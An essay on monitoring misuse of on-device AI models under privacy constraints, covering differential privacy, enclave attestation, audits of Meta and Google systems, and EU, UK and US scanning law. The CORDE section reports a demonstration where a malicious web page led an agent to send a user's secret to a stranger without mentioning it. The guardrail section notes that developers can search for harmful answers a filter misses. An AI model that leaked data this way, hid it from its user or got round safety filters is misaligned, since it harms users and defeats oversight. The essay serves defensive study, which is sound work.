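Differential privacy gives the 100 misusers the same protection as the other 9,999,900 people. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), Kearns and colleagues examined whether a system could protect only the innocent.

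Suppose an agency knows who has been in contact with whom and wants to find members of a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection. Everyone outside the group is protected. Each person's list of contacts is private data. The agency can find out whether someone belongs to the group only by investigating them, for example through surveillance or a medical test, and it can carry out only a limited number of investigations.

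Their definition uses the same inequality as before but changes which databases it compares. *D* and *D*′ may now differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The search then works as follows:

1. The agency starts with one known target and investigates all of that person's contacts. Whenever it finds another target, it investigates their contacts too, until it finds no more.
2. It gives everyone it has not yet investigated a score for how close they are to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share. It adds Laplace noise to each score.
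3. It investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a target in a separate group, and then returns to step 1.
4. It names or acts against only the people it has confirmed as targets.

Step 1 needs no noise because the agency always finds every target in the connected group, whoever the innocent contacts are. Only the jump to a new group depends on innocent people's contacts. Finding *k* separate groups therefore uses a total ε of (*k* − 1) times the ε for each jump, no matter how many people the agency investigates.

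Kearns and colleagues tested the private search on two real networks, one linking 235,710 film actors by joint appearances and the other linking 956,043 scientists by co-written papers. They chose the targets by simulation. When one group contained most of the targets, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17 for protected people. The private search fell further behind when the targets belonged to several medium-sized groups. When the targets were scattered among many small groups, both searches found only a few.

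Lin (2016), in *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm*, stresses that innocent people still lose some privacy under this scheme. Lin values it because it lets society choose the trade-off explicitly.

The scheme is hard to apply to on-device AI. The search did worst when targets were scattered, and a person who misuses a model alone may have no contact with other offenders. The scheme also assumes that investigations are never wrong. If the vendor replaced the investigation with the detector from the example, about 10,000 innocent people would count as confirmed targets and lose their protection.

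A more basic difficulty is that Kearns and colleagues treat guilt as a fixed fact, separate from the private data. A user's prompts to a language model are both the private data and the evidence of guilt, so the vendor can't tell whose prompts to protect until it has examined them. Kearns and colleagues leave this case as an open question.

Their definition also permits an agency to investigate the entire population and name only the guilty, which many people would reject. This would satisfy the definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because innocent people's contacts would have no effect on the result. In the same way, a monitor that read every prompt on every phone and reported only real offenders would reveal nothing about anyone else. Kearns and colleagues count each investigation as an intrusion, even if nobody learns of it, and doubt that an agency could justify checking everyone. Abelson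 and colleagues object to scanning on personal devices for much the same reason.

Two other variants of differential privacy protect some data less than the rest. In *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017), a rule marks each record as sensitive or not, and the guarantee covers only the sensitive ones. It also hides which records were marked sensitive. A vendor could mark every prompt as sensitive except those that seek serious harm, but the misuse detector would have to do the marking, and any harmless prompts it flagged by mistake would lose their protection. *Asymmetric Differential Privacy* (2021) applies the guarantee in only one direction for chosen data, which lets a system limit its errors to one kind, such as missing some cases but raising no false alarms. Someone would still have to choose whose data gets the weaker protection.

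Asif and colleagues come closest to addressing the open question, because their method uses the data itself to determine whom to protect. It treats a record as an anomaly if the database contains at most a set number of similar records. It fully protects every record that is normal or would become normal after a small change to the database, and gives less protection to records further from the rest.

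The method is better suited to finding bank fraud or tumours than AI misuse, because an unusual prompt is often innocent and a harmful one may be common. Suppose a record counts as an anomaly if it has at most 50 similar records. If 100 misusers all copied the same request from a forum, none of their requests would be anomalies, but a poet's very odd request would be, and the poet would lose some privacy.

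### The least revealing form of each signal

Of the methods considered here, only matching images against a list of known ones has an error rate low enough to find rare events, and it can't recognise new material. For everything else, a safety team can still learn a good deal from common signals, or from signals the device itself can act on.

Crashes and refusals are common and easy to recognise, so a total is enough. A refusal rate needs two totals, requests and refusals. The rate can show that a model refuses far more often in one language than in another, but someone has to test the model separately to find out whether those refusals were right.

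Repeated attempts to get around a refusal are a harder case, because the evidence builds up on one device. The device can count the attempts and slow down or stop answering after a set number, without reporting anything. The vendor can learn that a new attack is spreading from just the number of devices that reached the limit, but would need a device-level flag to find out who is behind it.

Detecting patterns of misuse across several sessions requires the device to keep a history, which is itself a privacy risk if someone else gets hold of the device. A program on the device could search that history for a few patterns the vendor has specified in advance, but the base-rate problem is worst here because such patterns are rare and easy to confuse with innocent use.

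| Signal | Least revealing form in which it is useful | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Population total by software version; on-device noise is enough if crashes are common | Does not show what the user was doing |
| Refusal rates | Population totals of requests and refusals, by language or region | Do not show whether the refusals were right |
| Warnings | Shown only to the user; population totals of warnings and responses if the vendor wants to adjust the detector | Users may dismiss correct warnings |
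| User corrections | Population total by type of error, with the types listed in advance | Misses errors that users don't notice |
| Repeated attempts | A counter that stays on the device; a population total of devices that reached the limit, each counted once | Identifying the person requires a device-level flag |
| Cross-session patterns | A history that stays on the device, with a warning to the user; a population total only for common patterns named in advance | Acting against a person requires a device-level flag and usually the content, and most flags about rare misuse would be wrong |

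## Can outsiders verify what the monitor does?

The noise in a published total protects Alice only if the server adds it. Her phone cannot check what the server does, and a vendor that skipped the noise would get more accurate figures. Similar doubts apply to every design that sends data off the device. A vendor might keep individual counts that it promised to discard, or use a classifier that detects more than the vendor admits. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator information, from verification, which establishes that the information is true.

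### From source code to attestation

In the most complete systems, outsiders can trace what a server does with a phone's data through five steps:

1. The vendor publishes the source code of the program that will handle the data. Anyone with the right skills can then find out what the program does, but somebody has to read it.
2. The vendor makes the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. This connects the readable code to the file on the server. Somebody has to repeat the build and compare the results.
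3. The vendor puts the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, on a transparency ledger. If everyone sees the same ledger, the vendor can't secretly run a special version for some users. Somebody has to watch for new entries and match each one to published code.
4. The server's processor signs an attestation that includes the hash of the software it has loaded. This proves that the machine started the listed program, provided that the hardware is sound and its maker is honest.
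5. The phone checks the attestation and the ledger before it sends anything, and refuses if they don't match. The phone does this by itself, but somebody has to examine its software to confirm that it really makes the check.

The system that counts new words for Google's Gboard keyboard includes all five steps. According to Cheu and colleagues, outsiders can detect a violation even if Google does not cooperate. The design assumes that the chip maker does not collude with Google. Google also sets a time limit on how long it keeps uploads, but outsiders can't verify that it enforces the limit, partly because it is hard to give an enclave a clock that the operator cannot influence.

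A ledger alone doesn't stop a dishonest operator from showing users one history and researchers another, or from going back to an old copy that lacks the awkward entries. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that readers can detect this by comparing their copies, or can rely on independent witnesses. Running the ledger inside an enclave removes the need for witnesses, but the operator could still run two such ledgers and show users the wrong one. Users therefore also have to confirm that the service writes to the ledger they are reading.

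WhatsApp's Private Processing, a cloud system in which AI models summarise private messages inside enclaves, is not a safety monitor, but it is the closest deployed system with detailed public audits. An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps its log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes this as a simple log. It lacks the mathematical structure that lets readers of some ledgers prove that nobody has altered an old entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare.

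### The software on the phone

All of this helps a phone check a server. In safety telemetry, the most sensitive software would be on the phone, where one program reads the prompts and another selects what to send. The vendor writes both, and the phone's owner gets no comparable proof of what they do.

An expert can reverse-engineer the software. Meta does not publish WhatsApp's source code but considers the app open to inspection because anyone can examine the finished program. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), an audit of Private Processing by the security firm NCC Group, points out that verifying the app's behaviour this way would take significant work. Users also depend on app stores to give them the authentic version.

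Outsiders can also inspect network traffic. This works well when a developer claims that a program sends nothing, because any message containing user data would disprove the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues tested local model software this way and saw no prompts being sent. The method works much less well once a phone has a legitimate reporting channel, because an observer can see the size and timing of an encrypted message but not its contents. A message meant to carry a few counts is too small to hide a photo, but it could easily hide a flag reporting the user for a crime. A monitor that warns only the user is therefore easier to verify than one that also sends totals, even if the totals are perfectly private.

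Vendors are starting to show users more about what their devices send. Pixel phones list requests to one of Google's private cloud systems in their network logs, and Meta plans to let WhatsApp users see what their phones contributed to Scam Alert's totals. These displays will help people notice mistakes, but they are less useful for catching a dishonest vendor, because the vendor also writes the software that produces them.

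### A proven program can still make mistakes

Even if every check succeeds and the phone has confirmed exactly which program is running, the program may still do its job badly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, using AI agents that run on someone else's server. Users want proof that the agent's developer is using the public safety filter it claims to use. The researchers put the agent and the filter in an enclave, which signs a statement covering the filter's code, the user's question and the agent's answer.

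Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to cheat by changing the filter, the signed statement or the answer, and the user's check caught all of them. Running in the enclave made responses roughly a third slower. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. A dishonest developer could also search for harmful answers that the public filter lets through. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

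Safety telemetry has the same limitation. A vendor could prove that it ran a certain misuse detector on every phone and added the right amount of noise to the total, and the total could still consist mostly of false alarms.

A verified program may also leave important choices to its operator. For example, Google's policy for Recorder lets the operator choose what question the language model answers about each transcript.

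### Published weights and secret lists

Outsiders can test what a classifier detects if they have its weights, as they do for Scam Alert. They could measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary messages in each language, which Meta has not reported. They could also give it thousands of messages about politics or religion to see whether it flags any of them. Before the limited release in August, Meta gave the weights to machine-learning researchers and asked them to confirm that the classifier detects only scams.

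Such tests can find an improper target but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible message. A classifier that also reacted to one rare phrase might pass every test. The training data would provide further evidence, but it consists of private conversations that users reported, so Meta could hardly publish it.

Meta reveals less about Private Processing. Eligible researchers can inspect its programs, but the company keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private and logs only their hashes. The hashes let outsiders confirm that everyone gets the same model and see when Meta replaces it, but they don't show how the model behaves.

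A vendor could log the hash of its list of fingerprints of known abuse images in a public ledger. Outsiders would then notice if one user received a special list or if the list changed just before an election. They could not find out what the new entries were, because hardly anyone may lawfully hold the images. Outsiders could therefore learn far more about a monitor that warns of scams than about one that scans for abuse images, even if both used the same ledger and hardware.

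### Weaknesses in enclaves

Attestation depends on the processor, and researchers found weaknesses in enclaves throughout 2025 and 2026. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against side channels, including timing and the size of encrypted data.

Other weaknesses require physical access to the server. In October 2025, the chip maker AMD acknowledged in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that researchers with such access had compromised the confidentiality of data its enclaves encrypt. AMD said its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks and that the company planned no fix. Intel took the same position on its own processors, including recent ones, in *TEE.fail* (2025).

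The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers have moved towards enclaves that sacrifice resistance to physical attacks so that they barely slow a computer down. Attestation alone therefore can't establish that an enclave is safe, and someone also has to judge who has physical access to the machine.

This matters a lot more for telemetry than for a bank that rents a server and mainly fears hackers, because enclaves are supposed to protect phone owners from the vendor, and the vendor may own the data centre. A vendor that wanted to exploit such a weakness would still have to tamper with its own machines and keep its staff quiet, which makes secret collection riskier and more expensive. But this is a much weaker barrier than the mathematics of differential privacy.

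### How much the defences cover

For simple counts, the one-message secure aggregation that Gascón and Raykova present offers the best protection against these weaknesses, because an attacker who broke the enclave would still find no individual values. But it depends on an honest committee of phones and can't protect transcripts that a language model has to read. Meta does not use this method for Scam Alert, whose individual counts are readable inside an enclave.

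Meta relies more on preventing anyone from singling out a user. Scam Alert uses a relay and anonymous credentials, so someone who broke into one enclave would get counts without knowing whose they were. This protects a number such as "three warnings today" well, but it would do much less for a transcript in which people mention their names. It cannot protect someone from a device-level flag, because the flag has to identify the device to be useful.

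The relay also has to stay independent of Meta. In Private Processing, it belongs to Fastly, an internet company. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users are ultimately protected by the damage either company's reputation would suffer if it were caught helping Meta target someone.

Finally, phones do not send data if a check fails. This protects against many accidents, such as a server running the wrong version, and against any deliberate change that alters the attestation or weakens the privacy settings too far. It does not help if someone has compromised the hardware without affecting the attestation, because the checks would still pass.

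Together, these defences make it hard for even the vendor to secretly learn about one person from plain counts. They protect free text much less, and they give the least protection to reports about individuals, where a mistake or abuse would do the most harm.

### What independent auditors found

Two security firms audited Private Processing for Meta in 2025, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, including eight that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. In some cases the attestation would still have looked valid, because it did not cover all the data that could affect the software's behaviour. Meta fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why.

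NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Both auditing firms found that phones did not properly check whether a server's processor had current security patches. NCC Group also found that Meta distributed an encryption key that users' anonymity depended on, and could have given chosen users a different one. Phones now get this key through Fastly.

These audits led Meta to close serious gaps before the public used the system. Meta had invested heavily in the design, but Trail of Bits still found gaps that it thinks other companies are likely to repeat, so systems that nobody has audited may have similar ones.

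The auditors also had access that outsiders lack. NCC Group could read private source code, and it says full verification would require Meta to open all the code and make every build reproducible. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Both firms examined the system at one point in time, and NCC Group cautions that the code at launch might differ from the code it reviewed.

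Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's cloud system for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), they report strong protection against a rogue employee but say that the system could expose users' data if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

Google controls both the system and the way phones check it. In the version Anderson and colleagues reviewed, the phone trusts a key that Google holds, and a central Google system verifies the servers' attestations for the phone. Google also designs the AI chips that process the data. Anderson and colleagues think Google can't avoid having this power for now. Computing on encrypted data would remove it, but that works only for simple tasks, and running a modern AI model that way takes millions to billions of times more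 computation. Google had already published hashes of the system's programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later.

Two systems from the same company can therefore offer quite different guarantees even though both use enclaves, attestation and a ledger. In the Gboard system, the phone itself checks the key service's attestation, whereas users of Private AI Compute, as audited, had to trust Google to do the checking. Protection against rogue employees is valuable, but it would not stop a government that pressured the company's management.

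None of these audits covered a safety monitor. The closest case is Scam Alert. Before its limited release, Meta gave outside researchers an early copy of the app so they could confirm that it reported nothing automatically and that message content stayed on the phone. Meta also promised to publish the program that runs in the enclave and the source code of the parts that affect privacy.

### Appeals, incidents and updates

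Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties for cloud safeguards like OpenAI's. All four would also affect monitoring on phones.

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that users have to trust from the parts they don't. Enclaves make the trusted part smaller, but users may still have to trust many companies. A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary relies on Meta's app, AMD's and Nvidia's chips, Cloudflare's log and Fastly's relay. A monitor built into a phone would add the operating system's maker to that list.

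Verification could make appeals fairer. Suppose a phone wrongly flags a novelist's question about poison. If the phone keeps the text and a record of which classifier version flagged it, and the vendor has published that version, an independent expert can rerun the classifier on the text and examine the mistake. If the classifier were secret, the novelist would have to rely on the vendor's review. If the phone had deleted the text to protect the novelist's privacy, nobody could repeat the test.

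Shiina and colleagues propose a way to investigate incidents without giving the provider everyone's conversations. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data inside an enclave. Before any data leaves, CORDE records exactly what will be sent, who will receive it and why, and the user can read this record later. In a demonstration with invented data, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger, and the agent did not mention this in its answer. The user found the disclosure in the record and asked for an investigation. A second agent then read the conversation inside the enclave and sent the provider a report that identified the cause without repeating the secret. On a standard set of agent tasks, keeping these records added 0.44% to the time taken.

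CORDE relies on deterring providers from misconduct that users could discover, so it works only if some users read their records. A provider could still hide information in a record by encoding it. If someone used the system for device-level flags, suspects could read that they had been reported. An innocent user would want to know, but police investigating child abuse would often object. CORDE handles each user's data separately, so it has no ready-made way to explain a population total.

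Software updates are the most lasting difficulty, because a proof about this week's program does not cover next week's. Google's design partly protects data that has already left the phone, because a new program could get the keys only if the policy attached to that data allowed it. But the phone's next upload can carry a new, broader policy. Google would have to publish the change on the ledger first, so outsiders could notice it but not stop it.

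Noticing such a change takes constant work because Meta replaces the base software of Private Processing about once a week. If a version contains a security fix that another company has shared in confidence, Meta may wait up to 90 days, and sometimes longer, before letting researchers inspect it. Publishing the fix too soon could reveal the weakness to attackers. But each version expires within weeks, so some versions could handle people's messages and be retired before anyone outside Meta has examined them.

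## Does the law keep device scanning narrow?

A public ledger can show outsiders that a vendor has broadened what its monitor collects, but only a law can forbid the change. Critics of on-device detectors expect lawmakers to expand what the detectors look for instead. Supporters answer that a legislature can specify what a detector may look for and punish companies that go further.

European and British lawmakers have worked on such rules for years, so there is now a record to compare with both predictions. Nearly all of it concerns images and messages people exchange, which makes it an imperfect precedent for monitoring on-device AI.

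### The EU proposal of 2022

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would require messaging and hosting companies to search for child sexual abuse material and grooming. The draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which a company can't read on its servers, so it would have to check them on users' devices. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes this client-side scanning as part of the original plan.

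Neither of the two bodies that must approve an EU law accepted this. In November 2023, the European Parliament settled on the position that companies should search only the content of suspected users. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by the community site anoni.net, adds that a judicial authority would have to approve each order, and that orders would be temporary and a last resort.

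The Council, where national governments negotiate, took two years longer. According to Euronews (2025), five countries failed to broker a compromise while chairing it, and Denmark succeeded in November 2025. The Danish text dropped compulsory scanning of private communications and any scanning of encrypted ones, but it let platforms such as Instagram keep scanning messages voluntarily. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), Italy asked that voluntary scanning cover only known images or, at most, new ones that had turned up in traditional investigations.

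By the time the final negotiations began, therefore, neither side's position still included the compulsory phone scanning that critics had feared. This is good evidence that political pressure does not always widen a scanning law, although governments took three and a half years to reach that point.

The three institutions then started trilogues, meetings to merge their versions into a single text. In June, Meister (2026) reported from leaked documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. Ten days later, however, the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026) described the agreement as keeping encrypted communications within the regulation, without creating any obligation to decrypt them or build access to them.

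The two versions protect users to different degrees. If the regulation excludes encrypted messages, a company can't use the regulation to justify scanning them. If it only promises that nobody will force a company to access them, it is more open to argument whether a company may choose to scan them on the phone.

### The interim law and the months without one

Companies need a special exception to scan private messages in the EU, because the confidentiality rules of its electronic communications privacy law, the ePrivacy Directive, have covered webmail and chat apps since December 2020. A temporary exception for child protection took effect in August 2021, and lawmakers extended it once, to April 2026.

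Parliament voted to narrow the exception, negotiations with the Council on a second extension failed, and the law expired on 3 April 2026. A day later, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. The companies blamed the EU for failing to give them legal certainty. Meister calls the continued scanning illegal.

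That episode weakens the case for relying on an expiry date to limit a detector. The companies kept scanning after the permission ended. They had built their systems years earlier, and many people found their child-protection reasons for keeping the systems on persuasive.

In July the Council sent the proposal back to Parliament. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that members voted 314 to 276 to reject the Council's text. The rejection still failed, because at that stage it needed a majority of all members, including those who didn't vote. Parliament then added an exclusion for encrypted messages, and a further attempt to reject the amended text failed by 276 votes to 286.

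The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028. It lets companies search messages for known abuse images, new ones and signs of grooming. The full text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), attaches these conditions among others:

- Companies may not scan audio, or any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".
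- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to work out the substance of what people wrote.
- A person must confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the company reports it.
- Companies must delete the data within 12 months of detecting a suspected case, and publish the error rates of each technology they use.
- National governments must publish how many children these searches helped to identify and how many offenders courts convicted.

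The words "will be" matter most for phones, because client-side scanning examines a message before the app encrypts it. A rule that covered only messages already encrypted might have allowed such scanning. France accepted the law but objected to this wording. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), it called the exclusion "very broad" and asked that the permanent regulation be kept clearly distinct from the interim one.

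The condition on text would be hard for a modern AI classifier to meet. A language model classifies a conversation by representing its meaning, which looks much like working out its substance. Regulators may read the condition more loosely, but a strict reading would rule out the kind of detector a vendor would most want for prompts.

The first conviction figures are due a year after the law took effect. Abelson and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence from the American authorities.

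### The negotiations of December 2026

By the end of June 2026, negotiators had agreed compromises on almost all of the permanent regulation except detection, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). They still disagreed about whether companies may voluntarily search everyone's unencrypted messages or whether someone must first identify a suspect.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November on the negotiating positions. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. Parliament's negotiators would also allow only known images, and they insist that searches target specific users and be approved in advance, which Rudl describes as a judge's permission.

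Governments are divided about targeted searches too. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises a Council note on the September negotiations, in which Ireland, the current chair, admitted it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages. Some governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. According to Meister, governments also doubt that targeted orders would be practical, since investigators can already demand a suspect's data from a company and examine it themselves.

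The Council's own lawyers side with Parliament on scanning communications without suspicion. Meister reports that they consider it unlawful and objected to the spring compromise for the same reason. A permanent law that allowed such scanning could therefore be challenged in court, and judges might narrow its scope.

The newest proposal, an Irish text leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' devices before encryption. Negotiators are also discussing a package that would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders.

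The member states' EU ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate. Reuter's report from that day mentions no decision and describes a deal at the trilogue planned for 8 December as far from certain. If the trilogue fails, the interim law and its encryption exclusion stay in force until April 2028.

The leaked text is only a proposal, and the Bar Association is warning about what it might permit. But an exclusion that looked settled in June was open again by December, less than five months after lawmakers wrote the same protection into the interim law. Critics can fairly say that a legal limit on scanning needs defending whenever lawmakers revisit the subject.

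### Britain's plan to block nude images on phones

The British government wants a detector on the device itself. In September 2026 it announced legislation to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image. Under the plans in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), companies would have to provide a nudity filter that is on by default and works across the whole device, including the camera and other companies' apps. Only adults who had passed a robust age check could take, view or send such images.

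In June the government gave Apple and Google three months to make these changes voluntarily. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, welcomed "significant commitments" from both companies but told Parliament they fell short. Nandy gave no date for the bill. The government says it will reconsider whether it needs the law if the companies act first.

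The plan goes well beyond Apple's Communication Safety, which blurs nude images but does not stop older teenagers from viewing them. The filter would be on by default for everyone, so adults would have to prove their age to turn it off. Abelson and colleagues' objection to detectors outside the user's control applies much more strongly to this plan than to WhatsApp's Scam Alert.

However, the announcement mentions no report to a parent, the company or the police. As described, the phone would only check each image and block it if necessary. The age check would create a new record about adults, though, and the privacy of that record would depend on who carried out the check and what they kept.

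In December 2025, the British government reportedly planned to encourage phone makers to block such images. Nine months later, ministers were preparing to force them to do so. This partly supports the prediction that scanning would widen in scope, since the government now wants a detector on every phone. It does not show scanning widening to include reporting, which is what worries critics most.

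### Ofcom's limits

Campaigners asked Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, to require client-side scanning because offenders use encrypted apps to avoid detection. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom replied that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

Ofcom's new rules require large platforms to detect abuse images, including ones nobody has seen before, but only in content that users share publicly. They do not require platforms to run anything on the phone. For encrypted group chats, Ofcom's guidance lets a platform judge a group by its profile picture, description or known coded terms, without reading the messages. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

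Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. It said it was highly confident only in tools for finding abuse images. A regulator can therefore narrow a detection rule because the detector isn't accurate enough. A vendor proposing to flag criminal prompts would face the same test with much weaker evidence. But Ofcom will consult on other harms next year, so the fraud plan may return.

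Section 121 of the Act also lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, including in private communications. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them. An order to an encrypted messaging service could in practice mean scanning inside its app, even though Ofcom cannot regulate the phone.

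Ofcom's statement describes what the current Act allows. The Act does set a legal limit, but Parliament can remove it, and the government had already promised a new law for devices two months before the statement.

### The EU rule on reading a user's device

Private messages and on-device prompts fall under different parts of European law. The EU's child-protection exception concerns services that carry messages between people. A prompt typed into a local model is not sent to anyone, so neither the exception nor the dispute over it directly applies.

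Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive keeps device scanning narrow by generally requiring the user's informed consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads information already there. The two exceptions are access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication over a network, and access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

The rule behind Europe's cookie banners covers phones and programs as well as websites. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule protects any information on the device, whether or not it is personal data, and that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

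The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered local processing in guidelines it completed in 2024. Under those guidelines, a company gains access to information on a device when its software makes the device compute a result and send it over the network. Most safety telemetry closely fits this description.

The effect depends on what the device sends:

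- A warning that the user has switched on and that stays on the device is the easiest to justify, because the user asked for it. The rule also covers storing information, so installing the detector without asking may still need consent. Hanff's complaint about Chrome's model file raises a similar question.
- A population total probably needs consent, because a model can answer questions without telling its maker how often it fails. Secure aggregation and noise protect the contribution after the phone has sent it, but they do not change the fact that the company caused the phone to send it.
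- A device-level flag needs consent that a guilty user has every reason to refuse. If a vendor made consent a condition of using the phone, it would struggle to show that users gave it freely, which EU law also requires.

The consent rule therefore works for telemetry about malfunctions, which honest users may be glad to share, but makes telemetry about deliberate misuse largely ineffective. It also makes an opt-out, like the one Gboard offers for model training, hard to defend for safety telemetry in Europe.

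The interim child-protection law suspends only Articles 5(1) and 6(1), which cover the confidentiality of messages and of data about them. Article 5(3) still applies, so a company that moved its permitted scanning from its servers to users' phones would have to satisfy it.

Article 5(3) is a strong barrier to a vendor that wants to add a reporting channel by itself, but a weaker one to a legislature that orders it. Member states may restrict the rights in Article 5 to prevent, detect or prosecute crime, according to the preamble of the EU's interim law. Such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and a court could strike it down.

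In November 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening the rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under that proposal, the part of the rule on personal data would move into the General Data Protection Regulation, with more exceptions. A provider could measure the audience of its own online service without consent, as long as it created only aggregated information for its own use. It could also read a device without consent to keep the service or the device secure.

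Counting how many people use a summarising feature might qualify as audience measurement if regulators regard the feature as an online service. Counting wrong summaries fits less well, because it measures the model rather than its audience. The security exception could matter more, and would plausibly cover a monitor that detects prompt injection, where an outsider attacks the user's agent. A user who asks for malicious code is not threatening the security of their own phone, though a vendor might argue that the exception also covers detecting such requests.

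### Compelled searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution creates a different obstacle by prohibiting unreasonable searches. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The amendment binds the government, not private companies, so a company that looks for abuse images on its own initiative does not need a warrant.

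A company's search becomes a government search if the government requires it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug and alcohol tests of railway workers counted as government searches even when federal rules permitted but did not require them, because the government had done so much to encourage the tests. A law that ordered phone makers to scan would be a much clearer case.

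If a court found compulsory scanning to be an unconstitutional search, it could exclude the evidence from a trial. Compulsory scanning might then make offenders harder to convict, including some whom voluntary scanning would have caught. Congress has avoided this problem so far. The federal law that requires companies to report abuse material they know about expressly exempts them from having to look for it.

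Supporters of compulsory scanning could cite the railway tests, which the Court upheld because they were meant to prevent accidents. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients, done without their consent or a warrant, because the hospital gave the results to the police. A compulsory count of model failures for a safety agency would be more like the railway tests, and a compulsory device-level flag for the police more like the hospital's.

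Even voluntary scanning can raise Fourth Amendment problems when a report reaches the authorities. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the American clearing house for abuse reports as part of the government, or its agent, when it opened an email that the provider had not read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more willing to rely on a match. Apple's 2021 plan would have reduced this risk because Apple employees would have looked at the matching pictures before reporting anyone.

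A British-style duty to block images raises less of a Fourth Amendment problem, because the government would receive nothing to use as evidence. Opponents would more likely challenge it as a restriction on speech. The Fourth Amendment therefore limits reporting to the police much more than it limits a compulsory detector that reports to nobody.

### Where the rules widened and where they narrowed

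The law has widened most clearly in how long it applies. The EU's temporary exception began in 2021, and its successor now runs to 2028. The Council wants to make the permission permanent. In 2026, the Council's chair proposed a compromise that would also extend voluntary searches from messages to hosting services such as cloud storage. Negotiators have provisionally agreed that the regulation should cover written instructions for grooming and abusing children, as well as images.

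The law limits scanning most clearly where it is compulsory or involves encrypted messages. The 2022 draft would have forced companies to scan encrypted messages, but Parliament and the Council rejected that. Parliament then secured an explicit exclusion for encrypted messages in the interim law. In Britain, Ofcom confined its compulsory detection rules to public content and left out fraud.

Since 2021, the EU has let companies scan private messages for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, and this scanning has not spread to political speech, copyright or ordinary crime. This is evidence for supporters' claim that democracies can keep a scanner to its original purpose, but it is only moderate evidence about phones, because companies do this scanning on servers. None of these laws has yet put a compulsory detector on a device, so nobody has observed whether a legislature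 would widen what one looks for, though Britain may provide the first real test.

None of the measures regulates what a person may ask an AI model in private. An AI-generated image can fall under the EU rules when somebody sends it, because the EU's definition of abuse material includes realistic images of children. The British filter comes closest to monitoring a model's output, since it would presumably block a nude picture that a child generated on a phone, just as it would block a photograph. It would not read the prompt or stop a request for malicious code or instructions for a poison.

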